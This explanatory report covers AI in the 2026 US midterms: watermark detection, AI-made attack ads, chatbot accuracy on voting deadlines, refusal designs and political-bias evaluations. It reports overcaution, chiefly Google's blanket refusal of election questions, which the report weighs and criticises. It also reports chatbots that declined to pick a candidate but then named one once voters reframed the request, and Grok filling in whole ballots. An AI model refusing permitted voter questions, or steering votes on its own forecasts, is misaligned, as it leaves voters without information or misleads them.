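OpenAI now adds both a watermark and metadata to images from ChatGPT and its API, because the watermark is harder to lose and the metadata holds more information. It also offers a public tool that checks an image for these marks. Google's Gemini can check uploaded images, video and audio for the SynthID watermark. These checks depend on someone suspecting a file and uploading it, which few people watching a television ad will do. Platforms could run the checks themselves, and OpenAI has suggested that social networks use the marks when they decide which civic content to recommend.

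### Why an unmarked file may still be fake

A valid mark is good evidence that AI was involved, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that a file is genuine. The file may come from a generator that adds no marks, including an open-weight model whose user has switched them off. Or someone may have removed the marks, which Bernard noted that OpenAI concedes is possible. A tool may also fail to recognise a mark. OpenAI's checker, for example, detects only the SynthID watermarks that OpenAI added. Some deception doesn't involve AI, and The Texas Tribune (2026) pointed out that misleading edits and genuine pictures taken out of context were part of election disinformation before AI tools became common.

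The absence of a mark is only weak evidence that a clip is real. Suppose 1,000 clips of candidates are circulating, and 100 of them are fake. Sixty of the fakes came from generators that mark their output, but 20 of those lost their marks as they spread. A perfect detector would find the 40 fakes that are still marked, leaving 960 clips, of which 60 would be fake. Checking for marks would lower a voter's chance of picking a fake from one in ten to one in 16, but it can't show that a particular clip is real. The check is even less useful if forgers deliberately choose generators that add no marks, as the most determined ones presumably do.

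A mark doesn't prove deception either. If a campaign uses ChatGPT to remove a lamp post from a real photograph of a rally, the result may carry the same watermark as an image of an invented rally. A candidate's staff could also run a genuine but damaging photograph of her through an image editor that marks its output, circulate the marked copy, and cite the watermark as proof that the scene never happened. A C2PA record could reveal this, but only if the original camera had signed the photograph and someone had kept the file.

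### Satire, a consented double and an invented scene

Some of the most widely reported AI ads of 2026 used humor. Citizens for Sanity, a Republican political action committee, paid for an ad showing a lifelike AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, wearing a dress and singing a parody of "My Favorite Things". The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* reported that the ad campaign cost six figures. In another of the group's ads, quoted by PolitiFact, Talarico appears to say that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist".

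A rule against depicting any real candidate would block both ads. It would also block a good deal of harmless mockery, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for giving up the rule. A rule against only deceptive depictions would probably allow the song, because hardly anyone will believe that a Senate candidate recorded it. The line about Jesus is harder to judge, because a viewer who knows that Talarico talks about his religion might easily think he said it.

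Labelling AI satire helps, but less than one might hope. An ad in Kentucky invented a romance between Republican congressman Thomas Massie and two Democratic congresswomen, with realistic footage of the three dining and laughing together. According to the Washington Examiner, the ad began by disclosing that it was satirical and made with AI, but someone who saw only a clip from the middle would have missed the disclosure. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, thinks voters may absorb the misinformation in an ad even when they recognise that it was made with AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

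The cartoon rule seems the best of the four for satire. Newspapers have mocked politicians in drawings for centuries, and a joke about Talarico loses little if he is visibly a drawing. However, OpenAI hasn't extended the rule to candidates. Under its announced policy, ChatGPT turns a picture of someone tampering with ballots into a cartoon but doesn't necessarily do the same with an embarrassing picture of a candidate.

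A candidate may also want an AI imitation of herself. Suppose she speaks no Spanish and wants a video in which her own face and cloned voice deliver her stump speech in Spanish, and she stands behind every sentence. OpenAI's 2024 rule would have prohibited this even with her consent. A rule against deception would probably allow the video, although some viewers would wrongly conclude that she speaks Spanish, which matters to some voters. Labeling works well in this case because a short label would correct that mistake.

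OpenAI's current rules lead to a rather odd result for the same request. OpenAI allows campaigns to use ChatGPT for translation, so the candidate may have her speech translated and read it aloud herself. But sending out a synthetic version in bulk would be scaled campaign messaging, which OpenAI prohibits. Midjourney would refuse even a still picture for the campaign.

Consent is also hard for a company to verify. When OpenAI introduced its video model Sora 2 in 2025, it restricted uploads of images showing a photorealistic person, according to the company's safety report for the model. Some of the voice tools in the 2024 test asked for a fresh recording of the speaker, which should have stopped people from cloning someone else's voice, but the researchers made the recording with a different cloning tool.

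The third hard case doesn't involve a candidate. Someone asks for a photograph of armed men outside a polling place in a particular town and posts it on the morning of the election. Rules about depicting candidates don't apply, and the picture could keep people at home before officials have time to deny it. OpenAI's cartoon rule fits this case well. A novelist or a county official preparing a training leaflet can still get an illustration, while a user who wants to frighten voters gets a cartoon that doesn't look like a news photograph.

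The rule has limits even here. The user could give the cartoon to another company's model and ask for a realistic version. The rule also leaves unclear which scenes "may discourage voting". A photograph of a two-hour queue might, but newspapers print such photographs after every election. A cartoon can also show a false voting date as easily as a photograph can. OpenAI says that its bans on election interference and demobilization apply to cartoons too, so it would have to detect the false date by reading the words in the picture.

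### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

AI-made ads were rare in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 of spending on them in that cycle, Rogelberg reported. The first three rows of the table show the project's running count for 2026. The last row comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter.

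| Date of count | Ads found | Spending on those ads | Ads without an AI disclaimer | Ads from Republican or allied sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 52% | 70% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% | 80% |
| 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | Over 70% | 81% |
| Reported 12 November | Not given | $187 million | Not given | 90% |

The spending figures cover what sponsors paid to run ads that contain some AI, and the AI part may be as trivial as a handshake that would otherwise have come from a stock library. The $187 million is therefore not the amount that campaigns spent on deepfakes. The counts also miss some ads. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) relies on AI disclaimers, news reports, data from the tracking firm AdImpact, and the project's own coders, who look for signs of AI. It describes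 the result as an undercount because it is often impossible to be sure how an ad was made.

That method probably overstates how common disclosure is, since ads with disclaimers are the easiest to find. Even so, the share of AI ads with disclaimers is falling. It was 48% in the Wesleyan Media Project's May report, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. Together with the September figures, this implies that only about 35 of the 131 ads added over the summer had one. No federal law requires disclosure. More than 30 states had some law on AI-generated media in political ads by June, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), and Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata.

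Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) described attack ads that put candidates in compromising situations that never occurred. Republican groups showed opponents beside figures such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, ran an ad in which a synthetic Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico responded that the ad's makers were "lying about a candidate in this race".

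Democrats used AI in ads much less than Republicans did, though Jasmine Crockett used it in the Texas Senate primary. Ridout attributes the gap to Republicans' more favourable view of the technology. Because of this gap, a strict rule on candidate images, even if applied equally, would have restricted Republicans far more than Democrats in 2026.

The tools used to make most of these ads aren't publicly known. The Wesleyan Media Project's method can identify an ad as AI-made without identifying the generator. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks, but that policy doesn't identify who made the videos. So we can't tell from the ads which company's rules worked. If Paxton's consultants had used an OpenAI model for the Talarico ad, they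 would have broken its rules on both deception and scaled messaging. If they had used a Google model, whether they broke its rules would have depended on whether the ad was meant to deceive. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, at most a licence would have restricted them.

Gemini can check a video for SynthID, so a researcher with copies of the 220 ads could upload them and count how many contain the watermark. Finding it would suggest that an ad was made with a tool from Google or another company that uses SynthID. Not finding it wouldn't rule them out, because an editor may have damaged the watermark while cutting the ad.

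## Answers about how to vote, who is standing and who won

Voters ask chatbots how, when and where to vote, who is standing, and who won. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That was about ten times the share in a week Anthropic sampled earlier in the autumn. Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue.

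Usage policies have little effect on the quality of the answers. They forbid customers to spread a false voting date, but they don't commit the company's own chatbot to giving the right one. Whether it does depends on how the company designs the product. The chatbot can decline to answer, send the user to an official site, search the web, or look up the answer in a database built with election officials.

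### Four designs and one changed deadline

A language model's training data ends on a certain date, and election rules keep changing after it. Anthropic's Claude couldn't give the dates of the snap elections that France called in the summer of 2024, because its training data ended in April. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) explains that the company responded by making the cutoff date clearer in Claude's standing instructions and in a banner shown to users.

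Suppose a US state moves its voter registration deadline from 19 October to 5 October after a chatbot's training data ends. On 1 October, a voter asks the chatbot when she must register. If it relies on its training data, it will answer 19 October, and if she believes it, she may register too late to vote.

If the chatbot declines to answer, it tells her nothing false, but she still doesn't know the deadline and has four days left to find it.

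If the chatbot sends her to the state's election website, she will probably find the right date, because the office that publishes the deadline also administers it. But she has to follow the link, and Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) cites research showing that people rarely click source links after reading an AI summary. (Democracy Works has an interest in this point, since it supplies the data that makes clicking unnecessary.) The design works worst when the chatbot shows the link next to an outdated answer, because the voter then thinks she already knows the date and has little reason to click.

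The voter gets the right date only if the model decides to search the web, the search finds the new date among older pages that still give 19 October, and the model reports it correctly. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test of how often Claude searches. It wrote over 200 questions about the midterms, on subjects such as candidates, voting procedures and election dates, and put each in three versions, making over 600 prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. Anthropic concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information", but the test didn't check whether Claude's answers were correct. If Claude didn't search, as happened on 5% to 8% of prompts, the voter in the example would hear 19 October.

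With a data feed, the software recognises a question about registration in a particular state and gets the date from a database. This avoids relying on old web pages, but it works only if the supplier has recorded any change and the software recognises the question. Democracy Works (2026) monitors changes with state and local officials and passes on even emergency changes of polling place on Election Day. Its data covers elections in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people, so it may not cover a village council election. Because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use Democracy Works, a mistake in its records could reach users of all three.

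Companies can combine these designs. A chatbot might take the deadline from a feed and link to the page where the voter can register.

### How Google stopped answering and started again

Google's approach in 2024 was to refuse election questions. It had announced limits for the United States in December 2023, and in March 2024 it extended them to elections around the world. When asked about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, Gemini replied that it was "still learning how to answer this question" and suggested Google Search, according to AllSides' *Google restricts AI chatbot Gemini from answering queries on global elections* (2024), which carried a Reuters report. About two months before the presidential vote, Google also restricted its other generative products. These included AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just made a major change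 to its AI search engine*.

Google lost less by refusing these questions than most of its competitors would have. Users who got no answer from Gemini could still ask Google Search, the world's most popular search engine, while Anthropic had no search engine to offer its users.

Bernard concluded from a quick test in June 2026 that Google had dropped the restriction in Gemini and AI Mode but kept it for ordinary search. But *AI and Elections* (2026), an audit by the nonprofit States United, recorded AI Overviews answering voting questions in September 2025 and again in late January 2026. Around 2 February, Google replaced many of these summaries with a bare list of links. Later that month, summaries reappeared on a few days and then disappeared again. Spot checks suggested that questions on other subjects still got summaries on the same days. Google had apparently relaxed its restriction for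 ordinary search and then restored something like it.

States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and the reply mentioned both accuracy and making AI search easier to monetise. States United treats this as an acknowledgment of a commercial motive, but the reply is poor evidence because a model wouldn't normally have information about why its maker changed a product.

In September 2026 Google moved to data feeds. Richardson announced that Search (including AI Mode and AI Overviews) and the Gemini app would show polling places and registration deadlines from state and local governments and Democracy Works. They would also show live results from the Associated Press (AP), the news agency that counts votes across the country. On the same day Democracy Works said the Gemini part was coming "soon".

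Google's choices about ordinary search probably matter more than its choices about Gemini. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters in which only 15% planned to get political information from chatbots. Many more were likely to come across AI answers in search without choosing to.

### OpenAI and Anthropic adopt data feeds

OpenAI announced its partnership with Democracy Works in May 2026. On 20 October it reported that the feed was live in the United States in all languages and covered voting locations and registration. ChatGPT also links to official sources so that users can check its answers.

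Anthropic began by referring users to TurboVote through a banner that Claude.ai has shown since 2024. The banner is separate from Claude's answer, so it appears even if the answer is wrong, but it doesn't correct the answer. On 14 October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude would start answering from Democracy Works' data later that month and would also provide live results, as The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported. The new answers would depend on the user's state and cover questions such as polling places and identification, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026).

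Both feeds arrived too late for one of their main uses, answering questions about voter registration, in states such as Texas and Florida that closed registration in early October. A Texan who asked ChatGPT or Claude about registering before the deadline probably got an answer from a web search or from training data. The feeds did arrive in time for questions about polling places, which people may need to ask until the polls close.

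Answers about results need different data. On election night, the only data available are a growing count and news organisations' projections, because officials certify the result later. OpenAI, which takes its vote counts from the AP, says that election officials remain the authority on certified results. A chatbot can also misread accurate data. If a candidate is eight points ahead with 40% of the votes counted, it might wrongly say she has won, even though the remaining ballots may come from places that favour her opponent.

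The companies say much less in their announcements about who is standing. OpenAI and Google mention deadlines, locations and other official data, but neither promises a complete list of candidates. A company could offer one using Democracy Works' data, which includes ballot information.

### Grok's wrong deadlines

The best-known case of a chatbot misinforming voters led X to change Grok in August 2024. Shortly after Biden withdrew from the presidential race that July, Grok gave false information about state ballot deadlines, the dates by which parties had to name their candidates. It repeated the error for ten days, according to the top election officials of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington. Only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, but the officials said its claims had spread across several social networks and reached millions of people.

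The five secretaries of state wrote to Elon Musk, who owns X, asking that Grok send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, which the National Association of Secretaries of State runs. Fernando reported that X instead had Grok direct users to Vote.gov before listing its responses. The officials called both sites trustworthy and thanked the company.

This was a fairly weak fix, because Grok still answered the question underneath the link. A link to a voting site also can't correct false claims about fraud or past elections. The advocacy group Free Press published an interview with the researcher Raelyn Roberson, Pressing Issues' *How Grok’s Demons Are Already Haunting the 2026 Election* (2026). She said that Grok repeated election conspiracy theories and that on Election Day in 2025 it gave someone instructions for committing voter fraud. The interview gives examples but no counts,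 so it doesn't show how often this happened.

Other chatbots have had trouble with past elections too. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Claude called allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election "a complex political issue" in a 2024 test and didn't mention that several official reviews had upheld Biden's victory there. A feed of deadlines and polling places would not have improved that answer.

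### What independent audits found

The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, ran the 2024 test. In January that year, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and other experts rated five models' answers to common voter questions. A majority of the raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One inaccurate answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. The testers used developer interfaces, and noted in the Las Vegas Sun that these don't always give the same answers as the chat apps.

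An old training cutoff doesn't explain every error. Nevada has allowed people to register on Election Day since 2019, yet four of the five models said that registration closed weeks earlier, PBS reported. The rule had changed about five years before the test, so the new rule should have been in the training data. The models may have repeated the more common rule from other states, or outdated information from older pages about Nevada.

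Researchers also tested ChatGPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, less than two weeks before the 2024 presidential vote. Jang, McGregor and Neill (2026), in *Inaccuracies, omissions, and bullshit*, concluded that it "largely failed" to give accurate and reliable information. They counted hedging and omissions as potential harms, along with mistakes, so their standard was stricter than factual accuracy alone.

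The later audits cover the products voters actually used in 2026, but they asked different questions and counted different things.

| Date | Products | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Five models, through developer interfaces | Answers rated by about 50 experts | About half inaccurate |
| September and October 2025 | ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews | 497 answers about six states | Factual errors in 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google |
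| January and February 2026 | ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews | 402 answers, nearly all about three states | No factual errors, but many incomplete answers |
| Published in May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | Over 3,100 questions on news topics, including elections | Factual errors in nearly 36% of election answers |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, AI Overviews and AI Mode | Questions about 63 close races | 13.9% of answers on voting logistics wrong or outdated |

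States United ran the two rounds from 2025 and early 2026. Its researchers asked standard questions, such as how to register in Michigan, and checked the answers against official state websites. The fall to zero errors is encouraging, but it happened partly because Google changed its format. At least 79 of the 402 answers consisted of links and nine words of text, so they contained no claim that could be wrong.

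Accurate answers were often incomplete. When States United asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 88.9% of the time, and Google's summaries did so 44.4% of the time. Arizona, which had at least nine declared candidates and was still accepting more, accounted for much of the omission. ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia for these questions, and neither product usually linked to the state's own list. Such omissions can be unfair to minor candidates even when every name given is right.

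ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 39.4% of its answers. The share rose to 88.2% when it was asked for the nearest polling place, presumably because it didn't have the user's address and so couldn't name one itself.

The May study found much worse results. Forum AI tested four chatbots, and 90% of their election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Because that 90% combines three kinds of failure, the factual error rate of nearly 36% is better for comparison with the other audits, although Forum AI's questions weren't limited to voting procedures.

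Other alarming figures from the autumn also need careful reading. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that nearly a third of voting answers in one study were "incomplete or outdated", which is a broader category than wrong. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported error rates "as high as 48 percent" in a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, but that is the highest rate in the review, not the average.

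The largest audit, which Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) published as *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, came out eight days before the vote. It describes 151,872 answers from seven products. The questions copied popular Google autocomplete searches word for word, so they are closer to what voters type than a researcher's standard phrasing. The error rates come from a sample taken in October, in which 5.9% of answers about voting logistics contained a mistake that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

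Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. If each product contributed the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarised McQue's report for NPR, describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. This is the same mistake as in the example of the changed deadline, and the most dangerous kind. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

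Claude's poor result and Anthropic's search test can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because a model can search and still report an old date. The October result also isn't a good measure of Claude's data feed, since Anthropic had promised the feed for later that month and many of the answers probably predate it. A score based on an answer's text also leaves out any TurboVote banner shown beside it.

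None of these audits can show what a particular voter will see. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that political scientists at MIT who are studying chatbots' election answers said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

### When a chatbot should refuse

A company that refuses election questions avoids embarrassing mistakes, but may leave voters worse off. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot how to register. At the October rate of 5.9%, answering them would give 59 people an error that could make them lose their vote. Refusing all 1,000 would do less harm only if fewer than 59 of them gave up or found a wrong answer elsewhere. Some of the 59 might notice the mistake in time, but people who think they have the answer have little reason to keep looking.

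For the average product in that audit, answering is probably better than referring people elsewhere, even if just six or so in a hundred would give up looking. Finding the right page among the websites of about 10,000 election jurisdictions can be frustrating. The choice is less clear for Claude. If its errors were as likely to be serious as the other products' errors, about 140 of the 1,000 people would get a misleading answer, and sending everyone to TurboVote without an answer might well have been safer.

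The comparison also depends on what voters would find without a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found in an August test that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, argued that such results should be compared with ordinary search, which was never perfect either. The voting audits report no such comparison. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes plans to test whether VoteMate, a nonprofit's assistant that uses Democracy Works' data, helps voters and how it compares with the other tools they use. The researchers also plan to compare its accuracy with that of leading general models.

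Refusals affect some voters more than others. In the October audit, 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, a technical error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Like refusals, wrong answers can discourage people. The AI Democracy Projects (2024) warned that many small, contradictory mistakes could make voting seem so complicated that people give up.

Google's refusal was reasonable in early 2024, when experts judged half of the models' answers inaccurate and Gemini could send users to a search engine. Now that reliable data is available, refusing all questions about deadlines and polling places is hard to justify. A chatbot should answer them from the feed, link to the official page, and decline to give a date when the feed has no record for the place. Chatbots should be more careful with candidate lists until companies connect them to official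 filings. They can name the candidates they find, say that the list may be incomplete, and link to the state's list.

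## Whether a chatbot may take sides or recommend a vote

A chatbot can respond in several ways when a voter asks which candidate to choose. Suppose Ruiz and Cole are running for county judge. The chatbot could state facts, such as that Ruiz spent 12 years as a public defender and that the police union endorsed Cole. If the voter says she wants shorter sentences for drug offences, it could match her to a candidate by answering that Ruiz's record is closer to that view. It could recommend a candidate by telling her to vote for Ruiz. Or it could try to change her mind, for instance by arguing that shorter sentences would be a mistake, which is persuasion.

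Voting advice applications were matching voters to parties long before chatbots existed. They ask users whether they agree with a series of policy statements and compare the answers with each party's positions. Someone has to collect those positions first, so few of these applications cover local races such as county judge. Language models that can search the web reduce this work, as *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* points out, but they also invent facts and have their own biases.

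### Where each chatbot draws the line

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should not volunteer political opinions and should present several perspectives where people disagree about the evidence or about values. If a user asks, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints. It may therefore write a one-sided essay, provided it would do the same for the other side. This default applies in Anthropic's own app, but developers who build on Claude can choose a different one. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to have no political bias.

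None of the main chatbots is supposed to pick a candidate when a user simply asks for one. In *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, the marketing company Evertune asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features "who should I vote for". None named a candidate. ChatGPT offered a neutral comparison instead, and Gemini called the vote a personal choice.

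Voters quite easily got around chatbots' refusals to recommend a vote. *"Who should I vote for?"*, a New York Times report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes some who photographed their ballots and asked for help. Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, sent Claude her ballot and asked whom to vote for, but Claude declined to say. She then asked for links to progressive groups and for help voting strategically, particularly to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate for mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a City Council member.

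This could be called matching, since Taylor supplied the goal, but the forecast of the race was Claude's own. The top two candidates advanced from the primary, so if Bass was going to finish first anyway, a vote for Raman would have done more to keep Pratt out of second place. (Bass and Raman both advanced.) A voter who asks for a strategy will often get a recommendation based on a forecast she can't easily check.

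ChatGPT behaved similarly with Chris Johnson, a Georgia Republican who asked it for the most libertarian candidate in his primary. It resisted until he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, then suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported that in September, ChatGPT told Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates "according to criteria you choose". He recalled that it had once refused to discuss politics at all.

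Grok has gone further. *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, describes screenshots that X users posted on the day of Virginia's November 2025 election. In them, Grok, given a sample ballot, recommended voting for every Democrat, although Elon Musk promotes it as an alternative to left-leaning chatbots. PJ Media also got Grok to endorse a Democratic redistricting measure in California. The screenshots show that Grok would fill in a ballot for someone who had stated no views, but there are too few to show how often it did this or whether it favoured Democrats elsewhere. The San Francisco Standard has also reported Grok endorsing candidates.

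| Chatbot | When a voter just asks whom to vote for | When the voter gives views or a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Declined at first | Compared candidates, then named one |
| ChatGPT | Declined and offered a comparison | Compared candidates, then named one |
| Gemini | Declined and called the vote a personal choice | Named parties in a research test |
| Grok | Filled in sample ballots | Named parties in the same test |

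In the last week of Japan's 2026 general election, Miyazaki and Hall asked five AI models which party each of 36,300 synthetic voters should support (*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, 2026). The voters differed in gender, region and political views. Changing a voter's policy views moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 7 points for demographic details. This is roughly how matching voters to parties should work, because a woman and a man with the same opinions should get the same answer. But all five models sent left-leaning voters to the Japanese Communist Party, although Japan has other parties on the left. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, a plainer account of the same work, describes a repeat of the basic experiment with the newest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

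A chatbot that gets a party's programme wrong gives the same bad match to everyone with similar views, so its mistake can mislead more voters than a friend's would. Campaigns can also influence the match. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that the tools probably favour candidates who appear more in the local press and on social media. Strategists have begun publishing material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points.

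Users may not notice any of this, because a match tends to confirm what they already thought. David Rand, a Cornell University professor who studies AI persuasion, observed that chatbots describe candidates in terms of the voter's own views. He has used one himself to find which school board candidates in an hour-long forum video were closest to his values. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that people may come away "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

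Without a chatbot's help, voters often do no research. Robert Siebelink, a Californian, faced 61 candidates for governor and filled in his ballot with Claude's help in under half an hour. Rikki Powers of Baltimore checked some of Claude's links before voting and still cut his research from about 20 hours to one. Matching voters like these with candidates is useful if the chatbot lists the positions it compared and links to them, so that voters can find its mistakes.

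### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure even-handedness

A company can't tell from a few conversations whether its model treats both sides alike, so Anthropic and OpenAI each run an automated test. Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite political positions. The 2025 version had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics in US politics. The requests included persuasive essays, evidence, opinions and funny stories.

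Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader reads both answers in a pair and chooses whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. It compares arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, and explanations on completeness, clarity and accuracy. Before choosing, the grader assigns a probability to each option. A pair counts as even-handed if the probability of "similarly helpful" is above one half, and the score is the percentage of even-handed pairs.

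In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their makers' standing instructions while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

Differences of a point or two mean little. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Claude 92% of the time about which pairs were even-handed. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Most pairs pass, so two graders would often agree by chance, which makes the 92% less impressive. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55.

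Anthropic also counts refusals. Bernard questioned that choice, but the scoring suggests a reason for it. If a model refused every political request, both answers in each pair would be equally useless, so a grader could reasonably pass every pair and the model would score 100% for even-handedness without ever discussing politics. In a milder version of this problem, the GPT-5 grader sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*.

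Anthropic argues that a model that won't engage with some arguments fails to help users form their own judgment. That is persuasive for essays and policy questions, but it doesn't mean a chatbot should answer when a voter asks it to choose for her, and Anthropic's own default is to be reticent there. Opus 4.1 refused 5% of the time and Llama 4 refused 9%, but these rates average the two answers in each pair, so they don't show whether a model refuses conservatives more often than liberals.

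OpenAI looks for bias within single answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version from each side. On immigration, the charged liberal question calls border policy racist and the charged conservative one calls migration an invasion. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers from 0, meaning no bias, to 1. It looks for five faults:

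1. dismissing the user's viewpoint
2. amplifying the user's political slant
3. expressing political opinions as the model's own
4. covering one side when the user didn't ask for that
5. refusing a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec

OpenAI counts only unjustified refusals as a fault, so its measure of refusals is narrower than Anthropic's. Among older models, o3 scored 0.138 for bias and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, but charged ones produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal questions produced the most. OpenAI found that refusals were rare and that the most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and amplified emotion.

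OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If 5% of them were about politics, up to one in 500 political answers could show signs of bias under the same estimate.

Both companies avoided the quizzes that place people on a political scale. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave such quizzes to seven chatbots and noted that chatbots have historically leaned liberal. OpenAI objects that multiple-choice questions cover only a small part of how people use ChatGPT. A commenter on the forum thread *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* raised a deeper problem when they asked whether a model that scored in the exact middle would be neutral or just biased towards centrism. Paired prompts avoid this problem because they compare how a model treats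 two requests, which doesn't require locating the centre.

### What one pair of prompts leaves out

Suppose a state is voting on a cap on property taxes, and a pair of prompts asks for two persuasive essays, one in favour of the cap and one against it. The first essay argues that the cap would protect retired homeowners, and the second that it would cut school budgets. Each has four paragraphs and cites two figures. The grader assigns a 20% probability that the first essay is better, 15% that the second is better, and 65% that they are similar, so the pair passes.

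Both essays could cite false figures and still pass if the grader didn't recognise the errors. The even-handedness score compares the two sides, so a mistake that harms both equally doesn't lower it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, tested chatbots on voter questions in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Sonnet 4.6 had scored 96% for even-handedness, but it gave accurate, specific and complete information in only 64% of its answers, compared with 89% for GPT-5.5. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day, which misleads voters of every party.

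If the grader had preferred the essay for the cap, the pair would have failed, but the headline score doesn't show which side got the better essay. A score of 95% on 1,350 pairs leaves about 68 failures, and the score would be the same whether those split evenly between left and right or all favoured one side. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing how many failures favoured each side alongside the total.

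Anthropic's test also covers only single answers, as the company acknowledges. A voter might read the essay supporting the cap and then ask, "So should I vote yes?" She might mention that she rents and ask her next ten questions from a renter's point of view. OpenAI's test excluded web search, so it didn't measure which sources ChatGPT chooses, although a voter asking about a current ballot measure would probably get an answer based on search.

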